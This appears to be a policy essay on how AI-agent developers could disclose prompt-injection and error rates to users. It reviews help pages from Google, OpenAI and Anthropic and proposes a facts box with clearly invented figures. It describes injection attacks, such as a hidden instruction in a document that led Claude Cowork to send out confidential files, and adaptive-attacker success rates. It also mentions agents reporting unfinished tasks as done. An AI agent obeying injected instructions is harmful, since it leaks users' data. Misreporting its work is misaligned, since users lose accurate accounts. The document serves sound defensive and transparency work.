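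People can miss attacks even when they do the whole task themselves. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 39 people did tasks on web pages that contained traps. Participants often failed to notice the traps, and 97.4% accepted a malicious privacy policy.

Developers who rely on user complaints have the same problem. If users report most wrong bookings but only a few hijackings, attacks will look much rarer compared with ordinary errors than they are. To publish a rate for attacks in real use, a developer would need to look for them in the agent's records.

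## How a developer could present agent rates

Users rarely notice attacks on their agents, so they depend on developers to tell them how often attacks succeed. Developers publish most of those rates in system cards, but the screens and help pages that ordinary users see mostly give advice without numbers.

### What companies tell users now

Auto browse, Google's agent for the Chrome browser, can shop, book travel and fill in forms. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns about ordinary mistakes, such as ordering the wrong quantity or reporting an unfinished task as done, and separately about prompt injection, but gives no rate for either. Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, and that monitoring its work is the most important way to protect themselves.

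OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect its products to the web. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shows the label on its settings screen for internet access. The same screen explains the risk and lets users restrict the agent to chosen websites, so they see both the warning and a safer option while they are deciding. But the label is either present or absent, so users couldn't use it to tell an attack success rate of 100 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges the risk low enough for general use, but it doesn't say what rate would qualify.

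OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a setting that closes many of the routes by which a hijacked ChatGPT could send data to an attacker. OpenAI's document about the setting, *Lockdown Mode*, answers a common question about whether prompt injection is a major risk by calling it a known risk when an AI system processes untrusted content, but doesn't give the size of the risk. OpenAI advised in February that most users don't need the setting, but users can't check this advice without a rate. The setting also turns off agent mode, so it doesn't help someone who wants an agent to book flights.

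*Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the help page for Anthropic's browser agent, puts the attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 below 0.08% and warns that "the risk is not zero". It doesn't give the number of attempts or the date of the test. In its system card for the same model, Anthropic reports a harder browser test in which 0.5% of attempts succeeded with safeguards on, affecting 3.9% of scenarios. The 0.08% seems to come from an older automated test, which Anthropic has since retired because its newer models scored 0%. Both rates are accurate, but the help page gives users only the more reassuring one, which is less than a sixth of the other. Anthropic may have neglected to update the page rather than chosen the lower rate deliberately, since the page still describes a model that Anthropic has replaced.

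Anthropic's advice also conflicts with its marketing. On the help page, Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent in work accounts with sensitive company data. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, promotes using the agent on internal dashboards and vendor portals through the customer's existing logins. Someone who reads only the announcement may well use the agent in the accounts the help page warns about.

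### Asking users to watch the agent

Anthropic tells users to stop a task if Claude suddenly discusses unrelated topics, visits unexpected websites or asks for sensitive information. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to similar advice for Claude Cowork. VentureBeat quotes him as writing that it isn't fair to tell "regular non-programmer users" to watch for suspicious actions that may indicate an attack.

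When Anthropic first tested its browser agent, Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited the company with devoting most of its announcement and support article to security, although he expected that nobody could build such an agent safely. He objects to asking users for something that most of them can't do, but he doesn't accuse Anthropic of hiding the risk.

The evidence supports him. In *Are You Sure?*, people who had seen a general disclaimer perceived a risk in only 8.6% of tasks with a compromised agent, even though the researchers asked them directly. Some attacks also leave little to notice. VentureBeat describes how the security firm PromptArmor hid an injection in a file that looked like a harmless document. Cowork then sent confidential files out through a permitted connection to Anthropic's own servers.

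OpenAI compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because many drivers in Teoh's survey misunderstood the name "Autopilot".

Some advice is easier to follow because the user can act on it before the task starts, without having to recognise an attack. For example, OpenAI suggests keeping the agent logged out of the user's accounts while it researches a holiday, and giving it specific instructions rather than telling it to do whatever her email requires. OpenAI's Watch Mode also makes supervision more likely, because the agent pauses on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab.

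Google and Anthropic both hold users responsible for what the agent does, even though only the companies have measured the risk. Each company should at least give users its measurement and a setting they can change.

### The drug facts box

A drug facts box is a short table that gives a drug's benefits and side effects as numbers, usually next to the results for people who didn't take it. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials of the box. American adults read real advertisements for two drugs. One group got the usual small-print summary with the advertisements, and the other got a facts box instead.

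In the trial on heartburn, 68% of people who saw the box chose the more effective drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the small print. In the trial on preventing heart disease, 72% of the box group correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of the other group.

These differences are very large, but the small print gave readers few usable numbers, so the trials can't separate the effect of the table from the effect of the data in it. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave people the same facts as a table or as text and found a smaller advantage for the table. Much of the benefit probably comes from giving numbers at all. Trevena and colleagues report that people were about 1.7 times as likely to understand a risk accurately when a decision aid included numerical estimates.

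Because attackers adapt, an agent's box also needs a test date and the safeguards that the developer assumed.

### A facts box for an inbox-and-travel agent

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent answers email and books travel for a user who gives it 50 tasks a week, or about 2,500 a year. Out of 100,000 tasks, four end in a costly mistake and 50 involve an attack. With the standard protections on, 2% of those attacks succeed, and half of the successful attacks cause harm. Attacks therefore cause harm in 0.5 of every 100,000 tasks, or to about 12 in 1,000 users over a year.

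The consumer version appears when the user is about to let the agent send email and make payments by itself:

"Should the agent send and pay without asking you? Out of 1,000 people who give it 50 tasks a week for a year:"

| | It drafts, you send and pay | It sends and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per person | 75 | 125 |
| People who lose money or send something they can't take back because the agent made a mistake | 25 in 1,000 | 95 in 1,000 |
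| People harmed because an attacker tricked the agent | 3 in 1,000 (could be 1 to 12) | 12 in 1,000 (could be 3 to 50) |

"Attackers can trick the agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page. These estimates come from tests in October 2026 with the standard protections on. New kinds of attack may succeed much more often. You can change this setting at any time."

The company buyer's version multiplies the same rates by her 2,000 employees. She also needs to know whether harms would come one at a time or all at once:

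| For 2,000 employees over a year | Drafts only | Sends and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Employees affected by a costly mistake | 50 | 190 |
| Employees harmed by an attack | 6 (could be 2 to 24) | 24 (could be 6 to 100) |

"Harms may come in clusters, since one malicious email that worked on one agent also worked on 60 of 100 identical agents. An attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in 12 of 60 scenarios when the standard protections were on and in 33 when they were off. Administrators can turn off payments or limit outgoing mail to approved addresses. We will send new figures whenever we change the model or its protections."

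The security researcher gets the test record, which should contain enough detail for her to recalculate every number in the other two versions:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 3.2 with standard protections; an older model answered 4% of requests |
| Test dates and tester | October 5 to 16, 2026; an outside laboratory that the developer paid |
| Ordinary failures | 80 costly mistakes in a random sample of 2 million tasks |
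| Exposure | 50 attacks met per 100,000 tasks; could be 12 to 200, because the detector makes errors |
| Attacks collected from real use | 5,000 attacks, each run once; 100 succeeded and 50 did harm |
| Adaptive attacker, with protections | 720 of 12,000 attempts succeeded, in 12 of 60 scenarios (95% interval 12% to 32%) |
| Adaptive attacker, without protections | 3,000 of 12,000 attempts succeeded, in 33 of 60 scenarios |
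| What counts as harm | The agent paid money or sent private data outside the account |
| Not tested | Instructions hidden in images; attacks spread over several weeks |
| Available to researchers | Scenarios, full records of each run and scoring code |

The consumer's estimate is based on the success rate of attacks collected from real use. Multiplying her exposure by the adaptive attacker's 6% success rate would be wrong, because most attacks in her inbox won't come from someone who has practised on her agent.

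### Which choices rest on evidence

| Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A table of numbers that includes the benefit | People understood drugs better with a facts box | Health trials |
| "In 1,000" throughout | Matching denominators make calculation easier | Strong health evidence |
| Counting people harmed, not attacks that succeed | The reader doesn't have to multiply | Expert advice and experiments on combining probabilities |
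| One year at the user's own task count | The permission lasts, and longer periods affect choices | Insurance experiments; the exact period is a judgement |
| A range for attacks | A range lowers trust less than a vague caveat does | News and health experiments |
| A sentence about new attacks | The range can't cover methods that nobody has tried | Judgement |
| Separate rows for mistakes and attacks | Users notice many mistakes but few attacks | Judgement |
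| Appearing at the moment of permission, beside a safer option | Shoppers and browser users acted on disclosures like this | Suggestive, since no study isolated these features |
| No attack success rate for consumers | They may mistake it for their own risk | Judgement |

None of this evidence comes from people choosing an agent's permissions. The benefit row could make the attack risk seem smaller through the affect heuristic, so the order of the rows is worth testing.

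### Why a developer might not publish this

A developer that publishes detailed rates can look worse than one that publishes none. In the browser test for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat compared the 31.5% with OpenAI's score, although Anthropic's browser products add these safeguards by default. The 31.5% was also an improvement on the previous model's 40.0%, which readers couldn't tell from that number alone. VentureBeat found that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave only relative improvements, so critics had no rate to quote.

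Headlines can also overstate a good result. Opus 5 scored 0% as a browser agent in a test with 129 scenarios, and The Decoder wrote that it "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection.

Openness also has some commercial benefits. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for breaking down its rates, and advised security leaders to ask every supplier for the same breakdown and count any gaps against the supplier. Only company buyers can act on that advice, because consumers have nobody to ask.

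Developers also choose their own tests. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, and warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk. Anthropic later ran the same model, apparently with the same safeguards, on a harder test and reported that 16.7% of attacks succeeded, about 12 times the earlier rate. Some of the increase may come from changes to the model's reasoning setting and the scoring.

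Anthropic deserves credit for moving to a harder test and publishing the result. It could have kept the old test, on which its latest models scored 0%, and advertised that score.

### Common standards and outside testing

A common test would make it harder for companies to pick one that favors their own agents. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark, and that the industry also needs standard tests of how reliably agents handle sensitive tasks when no attacker is involved. Gray Swan's shared benchmark is a first step toward a common test of resistance to attacks.

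But a fixed test soon becomes too easy. An older Gray Swan benchmark had only 19 scenarios, and Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that its latest models had largely saturated it. A standard should therefore set what companies report, such as the number of attempts and scenarios, the safeguards and the date. An independent body should keep updating the attacks.

Outside testers can also design fairer comparisons. In a one-week contest that tested Opus 4.8 and its rivals, Gray Swan hid each model's identity so that attackers couldn't single out one company. But the Claude models ran without their product protections, while the others ran as their makers offered them. A test meant for buyers should run every product as it is sold.

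Paying an outside tester doesn't guarantee a hard test. Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks on Claude's auto mode in a test that Anthropic commissioned, and Rehberger published a successful attack 19 days later. Under a stricter arrangement, the tester would choose the attacks, target the current product and commit in advance to publishing whatever it finds. A developer would have little reason to agree to this unless its competitors did too.

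### What the law requires

No major law seems to require a developer to tell users the failure or attack rate of an inbox agent. Once its rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require makers to state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but an agent that sorts mail and books flights wouldn't normally count as high-risk. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, but the developers document the results for regulators rather than users.

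California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The act focuses on catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, rather than on much smaller harms such as a leaked inbox.

Consumer protection law applies to rates that companies publish. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing showed the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. Enforcement like this deters false numbers, but a company can still publish a true number from an easy test. It can also publish no number, which the risk of enforcement may make the safer legal choice.

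### Would safe defaults do more?

Some protections work whether or not the user reads anything. Google has a separate model check its Chrome agent's planned actions. That model never sees untrusted web content, so hidden instructions on a page can't reach it directly. Google also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. Google Cloud tells business buyers that auto browse stops for a person's approval before it finalises a contract, makes a payment or sends a mass email.

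Defaults also have a strong effect on choices. *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2003) reports an online experiment in which 82% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though effects varied widely between studies. By comparison, a model's stated accuracy had only a small effect on how often people followed the model. If agent permissions work similarly, preselecting "drafts only" would probably protect more people than any wording on the screen.

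The company that decides which default is safe usually benefits when people use its agent more. Claude in Chrome used to ask for approval of every action. It now goes ahead with actions that pass an automated safety check, unless the user turns this off. The new default could be safer, because people often approve requests without reading them, or it could just be more convenient. To judge, outsiders need failure and attack rates for both settings.

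A default also can't reflect what a user values or what is in her inbox. One person may accept a 12 in 1,000 risk to save another 50 hours, while another won't because she has medical records in her email. A default strict enough for everyone would remove much of what people want from an agent, as Lockdown Mode does.

A safe default would probably protect more consumers than a facts box, but a developer can offer both. Fixed limits suit harms that hardly anyone would accept, such as sending a bank statement to a stranger, while the facts box suits trade-offs on which reasonable people differ. The researcher's version lets outsiders check whether the default is actually safe.

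### Testing the disclosure

A developer could test the consumer version in a randomised experiment with two agents that look the same but carry different risks. In the riskier one, 2% of attacks succeed and 4 in 100,000 tasks end in a costly mistake. Both rates are ten times lower in the safer one. Each participant would get one of the agents and one of four screens:

- a warning in words, like those that companies use now
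- the rates from the test, such as "2% of attacks succeed"
- the chance of harm per task
- the facts box

The warning in words would be the same for both agents, so it would provide a baseline. No option would be preselected, because a default could hide the effect of the screen. A second experiment could add a default.

Participants would then use the agent on a prepared inbox. They would earn money for each completed task and lose some if the agent leaked data or made a costly mistake. Serious harms are too rare to appear in an hour's work, so at the end a computer would simulate a year of outcomes from the agent's true rates and adjust the payment. The researchers would plant a fault in some tasks but not most, so that they could measure false suspicions as well as missed attacks.

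The experiment would measure three outcomes:

- Comprehension. Participants explain what the number counts and use it to compare two settings.
- Estimated risk. They answer a question with a clear denominator, such as "Out of 1,000 people who use this agent for a year, how many would an attacker harm?"
- Delegation. The researchers record which permissions participants grant, which tasks they hand over and which actions they check.

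Before seeing any screen, participants would also rate how much they mind a leak, a lost payment and an hour of routine email. The researchers could then check whether the people who mind leaks most give the agent less access, as they would if their choices were informed.

The main result would be the gap in access between the two agents, which should be widest with the best screen. If about half of participants let the agent send and pay, the researchers would need about 780 people in each of the eight groups, or roughly 6,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in that gap between two screens. That is about twice as many per group as they would need to compare average access alone, so a developer may be tempted to run a smaller study to save money.

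The developer should then randomly assign real users to the best screens for at least three months, with the same protections for everyone. That is long enough for people to get used to a warning and change their settings.
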